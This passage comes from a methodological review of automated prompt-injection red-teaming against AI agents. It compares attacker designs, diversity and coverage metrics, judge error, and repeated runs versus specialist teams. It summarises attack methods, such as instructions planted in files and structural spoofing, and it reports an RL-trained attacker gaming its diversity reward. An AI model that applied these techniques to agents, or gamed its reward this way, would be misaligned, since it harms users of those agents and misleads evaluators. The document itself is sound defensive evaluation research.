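On its own, the exploit role could work only with the candidates that ASPIRE had identified before the attacks began. The explore role could propose others, and its instructions reserve one test per round for a new harmful consequence if the map shows a gap.

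These vulnerabilities aren't the same as techniques in PIAtlas. The full system's 96 combinations involved 43 consequences and 40 places to plant text, but only six methods. Since most of the variety was in consequences and places, the gap between 81 and 24 is only weak evidence about whether exploration finds new ways of writing attacks.

Comparison with the general role tests narrow assignments more directly, because that role used the same map but had a single instruction to propose tests. Splitting the job into two roles raised the success rate from 34.7% to 52.4% on AgentDojo, and from 25.2% to 37.8% on AgentDyn, a second benchmark with more complex tasks. The split may not account for all of the gain, because the instructions for the specialised roles also contain detailed advice about repairing failed tests. Giving the general role the same advice would show how much the split itself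 contributes.

A fair comparison also requires the full system and the single-role versions to run the same number of tests. If each role kept its quota when it worked alone, the single-role versions ran half as many tests as the full system. That would not affect the comparison between exploring and exploiting, but it would make the full system's 96 vulnerabilities less impressive beside the explore role's 81.

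*ASPIRE* also tests a free-form attacker, which could probe the target and revise its attacks but had no map or roles. It never succeeded against Gemini 3.7 Flash on either benchmark. But it had to use the benchmark's fixed user requests, whereas ASPIRE could write requests that made its attacks more likely to work. Its failure therefore doesn't show that general attackers need assignments.

### One technique against Gemini

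Gemini 3.8 Flash's resistance fell from 60% to 36% of scenarios when the attacker could use only one form of structural spoofing. This seems to show that a real general attacker does not make full use of every technique. If it did, restricting it to one could never help, because it could have chosen that technique anyway. Damianakis and Psounis take both figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

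They use the result to illustrate a point about untested techniques. Let R_c be the share of scenarios in which a model withstands the best attacks in class c. If C is the set of all classes and S the set that an evaluation includes, then

min_{c in S} R_c ≥ min_{c in C} R_c

The left side is the model's resistance to the strongest attack class in the test, and the right side is its resistance to the strongest attack class overall. An evaluation that leaves out the strongest class therefore makes the model look safer than it is. A general attacker that rarely uses that class has much the same effect.

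The Gemini figures support this argument only if both attackers had similar budgets. Damianakis and Psounis give 150 attempts for the unrestricted attacker but no number for the restricted one. A larger budget could explain much of the difference in results. If every scenario were equally difficult and two runs of the unrestricted attacker were independent, the model would withstand both in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of scenarios, the same figure as for the restricted attacker. Real scenarios vary in difficulty, and those left after the first run would mostly be the harder ones, so doubling the budget would probably not close the whole gap. Still, without the restricted attacker's budget, the result suggests but doesn't establish that the restriction itself helped.

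Even with matched budgets, finding the right technique would still be a problem. Giving 150 attempts to each of PIAtlas's 34 techniques would take 5,100 attempts per scenario. AutoPI avoids this by giving each sub-technique a few attempts, but it risks abandoning one that needed more. Further attempts could go to the techniques that came closest. Damianakis and Psounis suggest limiting the sweep to the most promising sub-techniques, or rewriting a good attack until progress slows and then beginning the sweep, but they have not tested either.

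### What a list leaves out

AutoPI assigns techniques from the PIAtlas list, so it can find a weakness to an unlisted technique only by accident, when the attacker departs from its instructions. The coverage score wouldn't include that discovery, because the labelling uses the same list. Covering 31 of the 34 listed techniques therefore doesn't mean covering 91% of the ways to attack a model.

Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge this. They derived the six classes from an account of how models turn text into behaviour, hoping the classes would also cover unseen attacks. But they call this coverage a hypothesis that new attacks could disprove, and plan to update PIAtlas as attacks appear. Google expects the need for such updates to continue indefinitely. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, describes the threat as constantly evolving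 as agents gain autonomy and handle more varied content.

A general attacker could supply new entries for AutoPI's list, as GPT-Red's use of fake reasoning suggests. Once someone has described a technique, developers can add it to the list without changing the program. They can then use the list to make the attacker try the technique in every scenario, which a general attacker might not do. Developers who work this way still need both kinds of attacker, because the two do different jobs.

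PIAtlas also deliberately leaves out some kinds of variation. It covers the wording and structure of an attack but not where the attacker plants it, when the agent reads it or what the attacker wants the agent to do. It classifies a long conversation one turn at a time. AutoPI doesn't search for the meaningless character strings that optimisation programs can find, or for altered images that contain no readable instruction. An attacker could try all 132 sub-techniques and still miss a weakness that depends on any of these.

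Combinations are a harder problem because they involve techniques already on the list. The typical attack template in the public datasets combines three techniques from two classes. AutoPI assigns one sub-technique at a time, and the successful attacks from its first pass used about two on average, compared with five or six for its rivals' attacks. They were also shorter, with a median of 31 words, compared with 219 for CtH's. CtH's success rate may be higher partly because it combines several forms of pressure in one text, which AutoPI's assignments never require.

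Damianakis and Psounis could extend their sweep to combinations of sub-techniques, but there are 8,646 pairs, 374,660 sets of three and more than six billion sets of six. No developer could try them all in every scenario. One option they suggest is to use past results to select the most promising sub-techniques. That would make a search of combinations practical, but it would favour sub-techniques that have already worked, the same bias that makes attackers collapse.

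## How failures are counted and why the count can decide the winner

AutoPI's full sweep succeeded with more techniques than any rival, but CtH broke about twice as many scenarios. Whether the sweep won therefore depends on which of these a developer wants to count. The outcome of many comparisons between specialised and general attackers depends on a similar choice. Researchers increasingly report variety alongside the success rate, but variety can refer to an attack's wording, its technique, the harm it causes, or the defect it exploits in the target.

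A developer who wants to know how a target fails needs to count harms and defects. Two attacks may share almost no words and still exploit the same defect, so one fix would stop both. But the most common measures of variety are based only on the attacks.

### Wording and meaning

Self-BLEU measures repeated phrasing. It builds on BLEU, a score for grading machine translations against human ones. If p_n is the share of an attack's n-word sequences that also occur in the other attacks, and B is a penalty for very short texts, then

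BLEU = B × exp[ ¼ (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ln p₃ + ln p₄) ]

Self-BLEU measures how closely each attack's wording matches the others, averaged over all the attacks. A low score means the attacks share few phrases, so a paraphrase of an old attack looks new. The score also tends to rise as the set grows, because each attack is compared with more others.

Embeddings, the lists of numbers that Tava used to represent meaning, deal better with paraphrase. If x_i is the embedding of attack i, scaled to length 1, the mean distance between k attacks is

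d̄ = [2 / (k(k − 1))] Σ_{i<j} (1 − x_i · x_j)

Tava's measure of retained variety is a ratio of such distances, and it includes failed attacks. Attacks can also seem different only because they have different goals, so Damianakis and Psounis replace the goal and any names or account numbers with placeholders before measuring distance.

The same attacks can look much more varied on one measure than on the other. Morasso and colleagues report Self-BLEU scores of 0.02 to 0.08 for PCAP's prompts about the same harmful goal, which suggests almost no repeated wording. The prompts' average similarity in meaning was 0.62 to 0.67, where 1 is identical. Some of that similarity is unavoidable because the prompts share a goal. These figures cover only PCAP, so they don't show whether personas increased either kind of variety.

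An average distance also hides how the attacks group together. The Vendi score addresses this by estimating the effective number of different attacks. It starts from a table K of the similarities x_i · x_j. If λ_i are the eigenvalues of K/k, the score is

V = exp(−Σ_i λ_i ln λ_i)

The Vendi score of k attacks runs from 1, when all are identical, to k, when they have nothing in common. In an invented example, one set contains two pairs of identical attacks, with no similarity between the pairs, and a second contains four distinct attacks, each with a similarity of one third to every other. The mean distance is 0.67 in both sets, but the Vendi score is 2.0 for the first and 3.5 for the second. Since the maximum depends on k, only scores from sets of equal size are comparable.

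Both scores depend on how the embedding model measures similarity. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, point out that two injections can have similar embeddings but mislead an agent in different ways, or have very different embeddings but use the same strategy. Because diversity is hard to measure, OpenAI's researchers printed examples as well as scores in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*. They scored one prompt-injection attacker separately for the diversity of its attacks (0.21) and of its attack styles (0.56).

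### How attackers game diversity scores

These weaknesses become serious when a developer rewards an attacker for a high diversity score. The best direct evidence comes from *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (2025), which describes RL-Hammer, a prompt-injection attacker trained by reinforcement learning. Without a reward for variety, RL-Hammer converged on nearly the same attack for every goal. The researchers then trained versions that were also rewarded for scoring low on a chosen similarity measure. In the table, lower similarity scores mean more apparent variety, and the judge is GPT-4o mini.

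| Added reward for variety | BLEU similarity | Embedding similarity | Similarity according to the judge | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 100% |
| BLEU | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 100% |
| Embedding | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 99% |
| BLEU and embedding | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 97% |

Each reward improved the measure it used, but the researchers found the same underlying strategy when they read the attacks. The version rewarded for low BLEU similarity changed capital letters and swapped words, and its embedding similarity rose. The version rewarded for embedding distance put an irrelevant question in front of each attack, which moved the embedding without changing the injection that followed.

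That trick also led the judge to wrongly rate the attacks as different. Its similarity score fell from 0.96 to 0.01, even though nobody had trained this attacker on that score. Asking a language model whether attacks differ is therefore not a safe substitute for reading them. The researchers read the attacks but don't report how many strategies they found, so the extent of the gaming is uncertain, though the printed examples clearly show that it happened.

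A general attacker trained with a novelty reward can look as varied as a team of specialists while repeating one trick. Personas cause a milder version of this problem, because a new persona changes an attack's wording whether or not it exposes a new weakness. For example, Deng and colleagues' ordinary-user personas varied the wording but added little or nothing to the success rate.

### Counting types

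Researchers can avoid these tricks by sorting successful attacks into types. If a list has K types and n_j successes belong to type j, coverage is

Coverage = (1/K) Σ_j 1[n_j > 0]

The bracket equals 1 if the type has any success and 0 otherwise. Definitions of success vary, and the coverage Wang and colleagues report for QDRT doesn't require a success. Damianakis and Psounis note that capital letters and irrelevant questions add nothing to the count under this measure. An attacker could still raise its coverage by packing several techniques into each text, because the usual labelling counts every technique present, even those that did nothing to persuade the target.

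Coverage also ignores how the successes divide among the types. Two indices from ecology measure this. If p_j is the share of successes that belong to type j, the normalised Shannon index is

H = −Σ_j p_j ln p_j / ln K

It is 0 when every success has the same type and 1 when all K types are equally common. The Gini–Simpson index is the chance that two successes drawn at random, with replacement, have different types:

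D = 1 − Σ_j p_j²

D is slightly too low on average in small samples. *ASPIRE* gives a corrected version, 1 − Σ_j n_j(n_j − 1) / [N(N − 1)], where N is the total number of successes. The Shannon index is more sensitive to rare types, while Gini–Simpson is more sensitive to the most common ones.

Suppose Attacker X has 50 successes, split 46, 2 and 2 across three techniques, and Attacker Y has 12, split 4, 4 and 4.

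| Measure (invented figures) | Attacker X | Attacker Y |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 50 | 12 |
| Techniques covered | 3 | 3 |
| Normalised Shannon index | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Gini–Simpson index | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| Gini–Simpson index, corrected | 0.15 | 0.73 |

X has more successes, Y scores better on both indices, and they tie on coverage. The indices correctly reflect that Y doesn't favour one technique, but they are a poor measure of what a developer has gained. If X had stopped after two successes with each technique, its Gini–Simpson index would have been 0.67, the same as Y's. Its other 44 successes lowered the index without taking away anything it had found. A developer who wants a balanced training set can discard the extra successes.

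The Shannon index also depends on whether K counts all the types on the list or only those that appeared. Y scores 1.00 if the list has three techniques but would score 0.31 if it had 34, so any report of the index should state K.

### From types of attack to types of failure

*ASPIRE* applies both indices separately to injection methods and to harmful consequences. The results show that varied attacks don't guarantee varied failures. The table gives the normalised Shannon index for the vulnerabilities that ASPIRE confirmed with each of four attacker models.

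| Attacker model | Methods | Consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.775 | 0.903 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.765 | 0.874 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.794 | 0.770 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.768 | 0.593 |

All four models spread their successes over methods about equally well, but Flash-Lite's successes led to a much narrower range of consequences. DeepSeek had the most even mix of methods but the second least even mix of consequences. The Gini–Simpson index shows the same pattern, ranging from 0.66 to 0.68 for methods and from 0.48 to 0.74 for consequences. Measuring only attack methods would have made the four attackers look nearly equally varied.

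These consequence scores must refer to broad categories or to averages over several test environments, because no single distribution over the 43 separate consequences that ASPIRE found with Gemini 3.7 Flash could produce both 0.903 and that model's Gini–Simpson index of 0.74.

Counting unique vulnerabilities brings the score closer to a count of the target's failures, but the total depends on how finely researchers divide them. The 43 consequences, six methods and 40 places in ASPIRE's results allow 10,320 combinations, so an attacker can add many vulnerabilities to its total by using one method in different places. Some of these may be separate defects, and others may share a cause. A developer can check by fixing one and retesting the rest.

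Counting unique vulnerabilities instead of measuring success rate can change which defence looks best. On AgentDojo, the defence PI-Guard lowered ASPIRE's success rate from 52.4% to 42.0%, while MELON lowered it only to 51.0%. But MELON removed more of the unique vulnerabilities, 18.8% compared with 12.5% for PI-Guard, according to Damianakis and Psounis. Neither defence reduced the number of injection methods that worked.

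In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that their system found 47 vulnerabilities in the open model GPT-OSS 20B. With the same number of queries, human experts found 12, fixed templates found 18, and AdvPrompter, another automated attacker, found 23. All 47 fall into six broad categories, and Wei and colleagues classify 12 as novel attack patterns. The count of 47 therefore supports the claim that their system found more failures, but it is weaker evidence of how many kinds it found.

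### Steered and scored by the same list

Wei and colleagues' system must find attacks in all six categories, and one of its scores is its coverage of those categories. This is circular, because the same list is used to guide the attacker and to measure how varied its attacks are. A specialist team has the same advantage whenever its specialisms come from the list used for scoring.

*AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives another example, a system that attacks personal AI assistants that store memories and instructions between tasks. Nine categories of risk, twelve strategies, two stages of attack and five kinds of stored file form a grid of 1,080 combinations. The system counts its attacks in each combination and steers the generator towards those with few. It also gives the generator a summary of recurring phrases and scenarios to avoid, which may add variety that the grid doesn't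 measure.

Li and colleagues then describe their benchmark of 330 cases as spanning all nine risks, twelve strategies and five kinds of file, but twelve well-chosen cases could include each of these at least once. The 330 cases cover at most 31% of the 1,080 possible combinations.

The count can be circular because of how attacks are labelled or because of the list the labels come from. The labels are circular if a system assumes that every attack used the technique it was assigned. Damianakis and Psounis prevent this by labelling AutoPI's attacks from their text alone. But the count still includes only the kinds of difference listed in PIAtlas, and AutoPI varies its attacks in exactly those ways.

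They therefore ran two checks. One compares attackers at equal numbers of successes, because an attacker with more successes has had more chances to show a rare technique. If n_j of an attacker's n successes show technique j, a random sample of k successes contains on average

Cov@k = Σ_j [1 − C(n − n_j, k) / C(n, k)]

different techniques, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. In the invented example, a sample of 12 successes from Attacker X would contain 1.85 techniques on average, while Attacker Y's 12 contain three. Their tie on coverage therefore disappears.

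The other check uses embeddings, which don't depend on PIAtlas. The table gives results on AgentDojo with Qwen3.6-35B as the target. Every column of figures after the first covers 98 successes per attacker.

| Attacker | Techniques, all successes | Techniques, 98 successes | Mean embedding distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, full sweep | 31 | 22.9 | 0.47 | 9.7 |
| PIMiner | 22 | 20.4 | 0.45 | 9.7 |
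| AutoDojo | 21 | 18.9 | 0.26 | 3.4 |
| CtH | 21 | 16.5 | 0.32 | 5.9 |
| AutoPI, rewriting the fixed attack | 20 | 14.9 | 0.41 | 8.0 |

The full sweep keeps its lead, but its advantage over PIMiner shrinks from nine techniques to 2.5. In the embedding results, the sweep and PIMiner are almost level under the model used in the table, but PIMiner leads under a second model, with a distance of 0.53 and a Vendi score of 13.9. Under that second model, the sweep is also level with or behind CtH and the rewriting strategy.

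AgentDojo's fixed attack, which AutoPI tries first, explains part of this, because it supplies 98 of the sweep's successes with essentially one text. When Damianakis and Psounis excluded the scenarios this attack breaks and compared 132 successes per attacker, the sweep's lead widened to 26.0 techniques against PIMiner's 20.8. The sweep then also led on both embedding measures with either model. Its variety is therefore real, although the unadjusted count of 31 to 22 exaggerates it.

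Even with equal samples, which attacker shows more techniques can depend on the sample size. On AgentDojo, with eight successes each, PIMiner shows 14.3 techniques and the sweep shows 10.1. The sweep leads only from about 60 successes. PIMiner combines more techniques in each text, so a few of its attacks cover many techniques, whereas the sweep's attacks differ more from one another.

To measure that difference, Damianakis and Psounis compare successful attacks in pairs, dividing the number of techniques both attacks use by the number used in either. Subtracting the result from one gives the Jaccard distance, which averages 0.75 for the sweep, 0.60 for PIMiner, 0.45 for AutoDojo and 0.33 for CtH, though attacks labelled with fewer techniques naturally overlap less.

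Comparing attackers at equal numbers of successes also ignores how many attempts each success took. Developers pay for attempts, so they also need to know how many types of failure each attacker finds for a given budget. The equal-success figure helps explain that result because it separates the range of failures an attacker finds from its success rate.

### Mistakes by the judge

All these counts assume that the judge knows which attacks worked. Let p be the true success rate, s the share of real failures that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. The reported success rate is then

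p × s + (1 − p) × f

When real failures are rare, false alarms can outnumber them. Wei and colleagues report 89% accuracy for their automatic detector. Suppose a detector misjudges 11% of harmful replies and 11% of harmless ones, and 20 of 1,000 attacks worked. It would flag about 18 real failures and 108 harmless replies, so researchers would have to check the flagged cases before counting them.

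Coverage is even more sensitive to judge error, because one mistake is enough to count a technique as successful. If a target resists all 34 techniques on a list and the judge wrongly flags 1% of replies, an attacker that makes 100 attempts with each technique would appear to succeed with about 22 of them. An attacker that makes all 3,400 attempts with a single technique would appear to succeed with only that one, although both would have a reported success rate of about 1%. Judge error can therefore favour specialists, or any attacker that works through a list, when coverage is the score.

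It also favours attackers that make more queries. With Granite 3.3 8B as the attacker, PCAP averaged 169 queries per goal and Tree of Attacks averaged 37. If a judge wrongly counted 0.5% of replies as successes and its errors were independent, the chance of at least one false success would be 57% in 169 queries and 17% in 37. PCAP's judge agreed only moderately well with a human, so false successes could have affected the comparison, but Morasso and colleagues don't give the false-positive rate needed to estimate how much.

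Attacks on agents are easier to judge than jailbreaks because a program can often check what happened. In one kind of AutoRedClaw test, a program checks whether the files the attacker wanted to delete still exist. ASPIRE requires both a rule-based check of the harmful action and evidence linking that action to the planted text. A program can't so easily decide whether a long answer contains useful instructions for a crime, so studies of jailbreaks depend more on fallible judges.

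Even when a program confirms each success, the technique used still has to be labelled. Damianakis and Psounis had Claude Opus 5.5 label every text three times and counted a technique when at least two of the three sets of labels included it. They tested this method on 64 texts, and one of the researchers settled the labels on which trial runs disagreed. Compared with the resulting labels, 89% of the sub-techniques named in a single run were correct, and the run found 87% of those present. The test would miss any mistake that all the trial runs made.

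Claude's safety filter also blocked some requests, which forced Damianakis and Psounis to exclude 10% of the scenarios that PIMiner broke on AgentDojo and 5% of those that CtH broke. They excluded very few from AutoPI's runs, so the coverage reported for PIMiner and CtH may be slightly too low.

### Estimating the failures nobody has seen

None of these scores shows how many types of failure remain undiscovered. Ecologists face the same problem when they count species, and one of their solutions is the Chao1 estimator, named after the statistician Anne Chao. It uses the types seen exactly once (f₁) and exactly twice (f₂). If S is the number of types seen so far, the estimated total is

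S + f₁² / (2f₂)

The larger the share of failure types seen only once, the more types have probably been missed. Böhme applied this approach to software fuzzing, in which one program feeds another large numbers of generated inputs to find bugs.

Suppose an attacker has 12 successes of six types, with counts of 4, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1. Three types appeared once (f₁ = 3) and one appeared twice (f₂ = 1), so Chao1 gives 6 + 9/2 = 10.5 types. A common version for small samples adds f₁(f₁ − 1) / [2(f₂ + 1)] to the six observed types instead, and gives 7.5. The gap between the two estimates shows that 12 successes give little information about unseen types. The related Good–Turing formula estimates the chance that the next success will be of a new type as f₁/n, where n is the number of successes, or 3/12 here.

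Chao1 is useful only if researchers let new failure types emerge from the attacks, because with a fixed list the total can't exceed the number of entries. ASPIRE's unique vulnerabilities would suit Chao1 better, but ASPIRE deliberately repeats successful attacks to verify them. These repeats would turn types seen once into types seen twice and make the estimate too low.

Collapse causes a similar problem. Attacker X's three techniques appeared 46, 2 and 2 times, so f₁ is zero and the Chao1 estimate is that no techniques are missing. That estimate covers only what X would find if it carried on in the same way, so it excludes weaknesses that X never looks for. A developer who took it as an estimate of all the target's weaknesses would be falsely reassured.

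Researchers could reduce the effect of repetition by making several separate runs and counting how many runs found each type. The Chao2 estimator uses the number of types found in exactly one run and the number found in exactly two. The runs must still be free to find different things, and the estimate is still sensitive to labelling mistakes. In the example with 12 successes, removing one falsely labelled type that appeared once would lower the Chao1 estimate from 10.5 to 7.

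### Whether variety helps the defender

Damianakis and Psounis did not train a model on AutoPI's attacks, so they can't say whether its wider coverage would produce a better defence than CtH's more frequent successes.

Their warning against narrow training rests partly on an experiment by He and colleagues, who trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on fixed attacks plus clustered ones from RL-Hammer. After training, the success rate of an unseen family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. The share of ordinary tasks the model completed when nobody attacked it also fell, from 61.9% to 49.5%.

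The same experiment also gives reasons to doubt that narrow training is harmful overall. The average success rate of all the fixed attacks kept out of training fell from 33.3% before any of this training to 19.6% afterwards, and that of an adaptive attack fell from 57.5% to 40.0%. The rise in one family shows that training can leave or worsen a gap, but it doesn't show that more varied attacks would have closed it.

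He and colleagues tested variety more directly by training RL-Hammer with and without a reward for new strategies. A language model described the strategy behind each attack, and the system compared the description with a growing dictionary of earlier strategies. Attacks whose descriptions fit the dictionary poorly received a larger reward. Superficial changes therefore raise this reward less than they would raise one based on wording, but the method again relies on a language model to recognise what is new.

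They divided each run into phases of 50 training steps and trained a fresh defender on the attacks from each phase. Without the reward for variety, the rate at which unseen attacks succeeded against these defenders rose from 20% in the first phase to 25% in the fifth. With the reward, it fell from 50% to 20%. The trend favours variety, but the final difference is only five percentage points, and the first-phase defender trained without the reward was already as good as the last-phase defender trained with it.

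The defender's training made a clearer difference. When He and colleagues also taught it to check whether each action followed from the user's request, the average success rate of the unseen fixed attacks fell from 19.6% to 4.2%. Their complete system combines this reasoning with varied attacks and keeps the success rates of six adaptive attacks below 10%, so that result can't be credited to variety alone.

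Morasso and colleagues provide evidence that attacks from personas can be useful training data. They trained three models of eight or nine billion parameters on 300 successful PCAP prompts, six for each of 50 goals. The trained models caught 96–100% of a separate set of 400 harmful requests, up from 26–36% before training. The reported precision implies that they also wrongly rejected roughly 12 to 26 of 400 harmless requests.

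They then attacked the trained models with PCAP again. When Granite 3.3 8B attacked its own trained version, PCAP's success rate fell from 100% to 33.7%, and the average number of queries rose from 85 to 433. Qwen 3.5 9B also became much harder to break. The attack success rate on Llama 3.1 8B barely fell, although PCAP needed two to four times as many queries. An attacker that adapts can therefore still break a model that scores well on a fixed set of requests.

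These comparisons show that training on PCAP's attacks can help, but they don't show that the personas made the training better. Testing that would require training another set of models on 300 successful prompts from Tree of Attacks, with the same goals and amount of training. If those models resisted new attacks equally well, PCAP's greater variety would have added nothing to the defence.

Research on jailbreaks comes closer to a controlled test. Damianakis and Psounis cite *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2026), in which Dabas and colleagues found that models resisted unseen attacks better when the same number of training examples covered more attack skills. This supports the case for variety more directly than the results from He and colleagues or PCAP, but it doesn't show that varied wording or a wider choice of personas would have the same effect.

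## Whether specialists beat repeated runs of the same attacker

Even if varied attacks make better training data, a developer may not need specialists to get them. The cheapest option is to run the same attacker again, which may find something new because a language model picks its words partly at random. Ten specialists therefore need to find more failures than ten runs of the same attacker do.

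Most studies of specialists do not compare them with repeated runs of the same attacker. Morasso and colleagues compared PCAP's six personas with a single search that issued fewer queries. Wang and colleagues found that in QDRT, several attackers with no division of styles already beat one. AutoPI's three rivals together covered more techniques than any one of them, but Damianakis and Psounis did not test the best one alone with three times the budget.

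### How good a specialist has to be

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a general attacker finds failure A on half of its runs and failure B on a tenth of them. Two runs find 0.75 + 0.19 = 0.94 distinct failures on average. If a specialist that looks only for B replaces one of those runs, the pair is less likely to find A. To do better than two general runs, the specialist must therefore find B on more than about 38% of its runs, nearly four times the general attacker's rate.

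This changes as runs accumulate. After nine runs, the general attacker has almost certainly found A, and a tenth run would add only about 0.04 new failures on average. A specialist is then the better choice if it finds B on more than 10% of its runs. Specialists are therefore most likely to help once repeated general runs have stopped finding new failures.

Two general attackers with different strengths are a safer combination. If one finds failure A with probability a and failure B with probability b, and the other has these probabilities reversed, one run of each finds (a − b)² more failures on average than two runs of either. This gain is never negative, but it is small if the attackers have similar strengths. If one attacker is much weaker overall, the gain can disappear.

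### Identical runs find different things

Specialists can find it hard to beat repeated runs of one attacker. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes ten runs of a program that uses a language model to look for software flaws. All ten used identical settings on the same copy of Pillow, a Python image library. Each run reported between 125 and 147 possible flaws, and together they reported 243, but only 56 appeared in all ten. Three runs together reported 184 on average, about 76% of the total. A team of three specialists that reported 160 would therefore have found more than any single run, but fewer than three runs found on average.

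The program gave contradictory verdicts in different runs on only 509 of the 8,115 places it examined in the code. But most of the code was sound, so the list of findings was short and these disagreements had a large effect on it. Pooling runs also pools their false alarms, so more findings may not mean proportionally more real flaws.

Agents that act over many steps vary even more from run to run. *Agentic Security* (2026) gives an upper bound on the probability that two runs follow the same path. If a run contains L random decisions, and each has a probability of at most κ of coming out the same way twice, the bound is κ^L. With 200 decisions and κ = 0.99, it is 13%.

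Different paths don't always lead to different flaws, however, because many sequences of steps can exploit the same weakness. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), GPT-4o mini took 98 different paths in 100 attacks on the same system and fully broke into it in 56 of them. The paper still treats this variety of paths as better coverage of possible attacks. It recommends at least 30 runs for each pairing of model and target, far more than most studies of specialist attackers use.

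Pooling results from several runs can help even when every run uses the same kind of agent. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) tested an agent that inspects a model and its training data for signs that someone has trained the model to misbehave. With the threshold set to allow no false alarms, a single audit caught 5.6% of the altered models, while combining several audits by the same kind of agent caught 49.4%. If those audits had used agents with different personas, readers could easily have credited the improvement to the personas.

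### Seeds and teams in the Go-Explore study

*Large Empirical Case Study* (Bhatt, Wood and colleagues, 2026) compared a team of attackers against a single attacker, and also ran copies of one agent. The target, an agent based on GPT-4o mini, could read and write files, handle email, browse the web and run commands. Some of the files contained planted instructions. The attacker was adapted from Go-Explore, a search algorithm that keeps an archive of the states it has reached, returns to one it has rarely visited and tries something new from there.

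Any episode that triggered a security rule counted as a finding. A finding counted as a verified attack only if the agent read a planted instruction and immediately took a dangerous action that succeeded. Bhatt and colleagues estimate that 70–90% of findings were false positives.

They first tested two versions of the search with five random seeds, the numbers that start a program's random choices. One version treated two states as the same if the agent had used the same tools. The other also compared the details of the tool calls, their outputs and the recent messages. The table shows the number of findings in 90 seconds.

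| How the search compares states | Seed 42 | Seed 123 | Seed 456 | Seed 789 | Seed 1337 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By tool names only | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.8 |
| By full details | 16 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4.6 |

Anyone who tried only seed 42 would have concluded that the detailed version was eight times better. Without that seed, both versions average exactly 1.75. The 16 findings may not have been worth much, since another run with the same seed and apparently the same settings also produced 16, none of them a verified attack. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that averages settle after three or four seeds, but they base this on one ordering of five seeds and advise others to check for themselves.

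The team comparison used only seed 42. Each line-up had 180 seconds in total.

| Line-up | Findings | Verified attacks | Types of attack | Tool calls by the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One optimised agent | 26 | 5 | 1 | 90 |
| Three copies of a simple agent, 60 seconds each | 7 | 3 | 2 | 40 |
| Three agents with different strategies, 60 seconds each | 16 | 2 | 2 | 99 |
| One simple agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

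All five of the optimised agent's attacks made the target write something it shouldn't have. The mixed team found one attack of that type and one that made the target read a secret file. Bhatt and colleagues conclude that a single optimised agent finds more attacks, while a team finds more types of attack.

The three copies found one more attack than the mixed team and as many types, with fewer than half as many tool calls, which weakens the case for mixing strategies. Both of the mixed team's attacks, and so all of its variety, came from the agent that compared states by tool names and had no enhancements. The agent with prompts aimed at particular weaknesses found nothing, and the one with extra rewards for promising behaviour produced two findings, neither verified.

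The counts are also too small to rank the line-ups. If each of the seven attacks was equally likely to come from the optimised agent or the mixed team, a split at least as uneven as five to two would occur about 45% of the time. The single agent also had optimisations that the team's members lacked, so the two line-ups differed in more than the number of agents.

Other runs show that any one result is weak evidence. The three copies shared a seed, yet only one produced any findings, presumably because GPT-4o mini's replies still varied. The lone simple agent found nothing because the target never used a tool. But in a separate 150-second run, with a filter that blocked suspicious text, a simple agent found six verified attacks of three types, which was more attacks and more types than either team found. That run involved 411 tool calls, so the amount of effort differed between runs of the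 same length.

A larger experiment ran between one and 100 agents for 60 seconds each, varying only the seed. The number of attack types levelled off at four with about 20 agents. Running 100 agents took five times as much computing as running 20 and produced 54 attacks, but all were of the same four types. Twenty unspecialised agents therefore found twice as many types as the mixed team of three, though with far more time.

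Specialists might help at this point, but Bhatt and colleagues did not test whether adding them would turn up a fifth type. There may not have been many left to find, as the study names only five. With the filter switched on, the agents found only one type however many of them ran, because the filter blocked all the others.

### Repetition against a mix of models

*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) offers a cleaner test of variety against repetition, in the related task of finding known software flaws. The benchmark contains 95 published flaws from eight open-source projects. A scanner receives the source files containing a flaw, but no description of it. A judge model gives credit only if the scanner's report identifies the same code, cause, conditions for attack and consequence as the published flaw.

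Ten inexpensive models each searched for all 95 flaws four times. They used the same prompts and procedure for filtering reports, so the experiment varied the model but not the strategy.

GPT-5.6 Luna found 65 flaws in four passes, the most of any single model. One pass from each of the four leading models found 68 on average, over all 256 ways of choosing one pass per model. The other three models each found only 56 to 62 flaws in four passes, so they were weaker than Luna but found flaws it missed. As in the invented example, combining models with different strengths found more flaws than running the best one again.

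Repeating passes still helped more than mixing models. Going from one pass to four added about 12 to 20 flaws to each model's total, whereas replacing three of Luna's four passes with passes from other models added only three. That gain of three could easily be smaller, or reversed, on another set of flaws. Simecek and colleagues picked the four models after seeing their results and call the comparison exploratory.

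Comparing a mix of models with a single run of one model can overstate the benefit of the mix. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), five models checked AI benchmarks for mistakes and together found 20 of 24 known ones, while the best single model found 13. Because this compares five searches with one, the best model might have found some of the seven extra mistakes if it had also searched five times.

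Mixing models has a clearer advantage on cost. Twelve passes divided among three cheap models found 70 flaws for $66, while four passes of Luna found 65 for $128. This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of variety, because the mix also had three times as many passes. A fairer test would compare the mix with twelve passes of the best cheap model, but each model ran only four times under the same conditions. In earlier work by the same company, reaching a set level of reliability cost about $41 by repeating the strongest model and less than $1 with a mix of cheap models.

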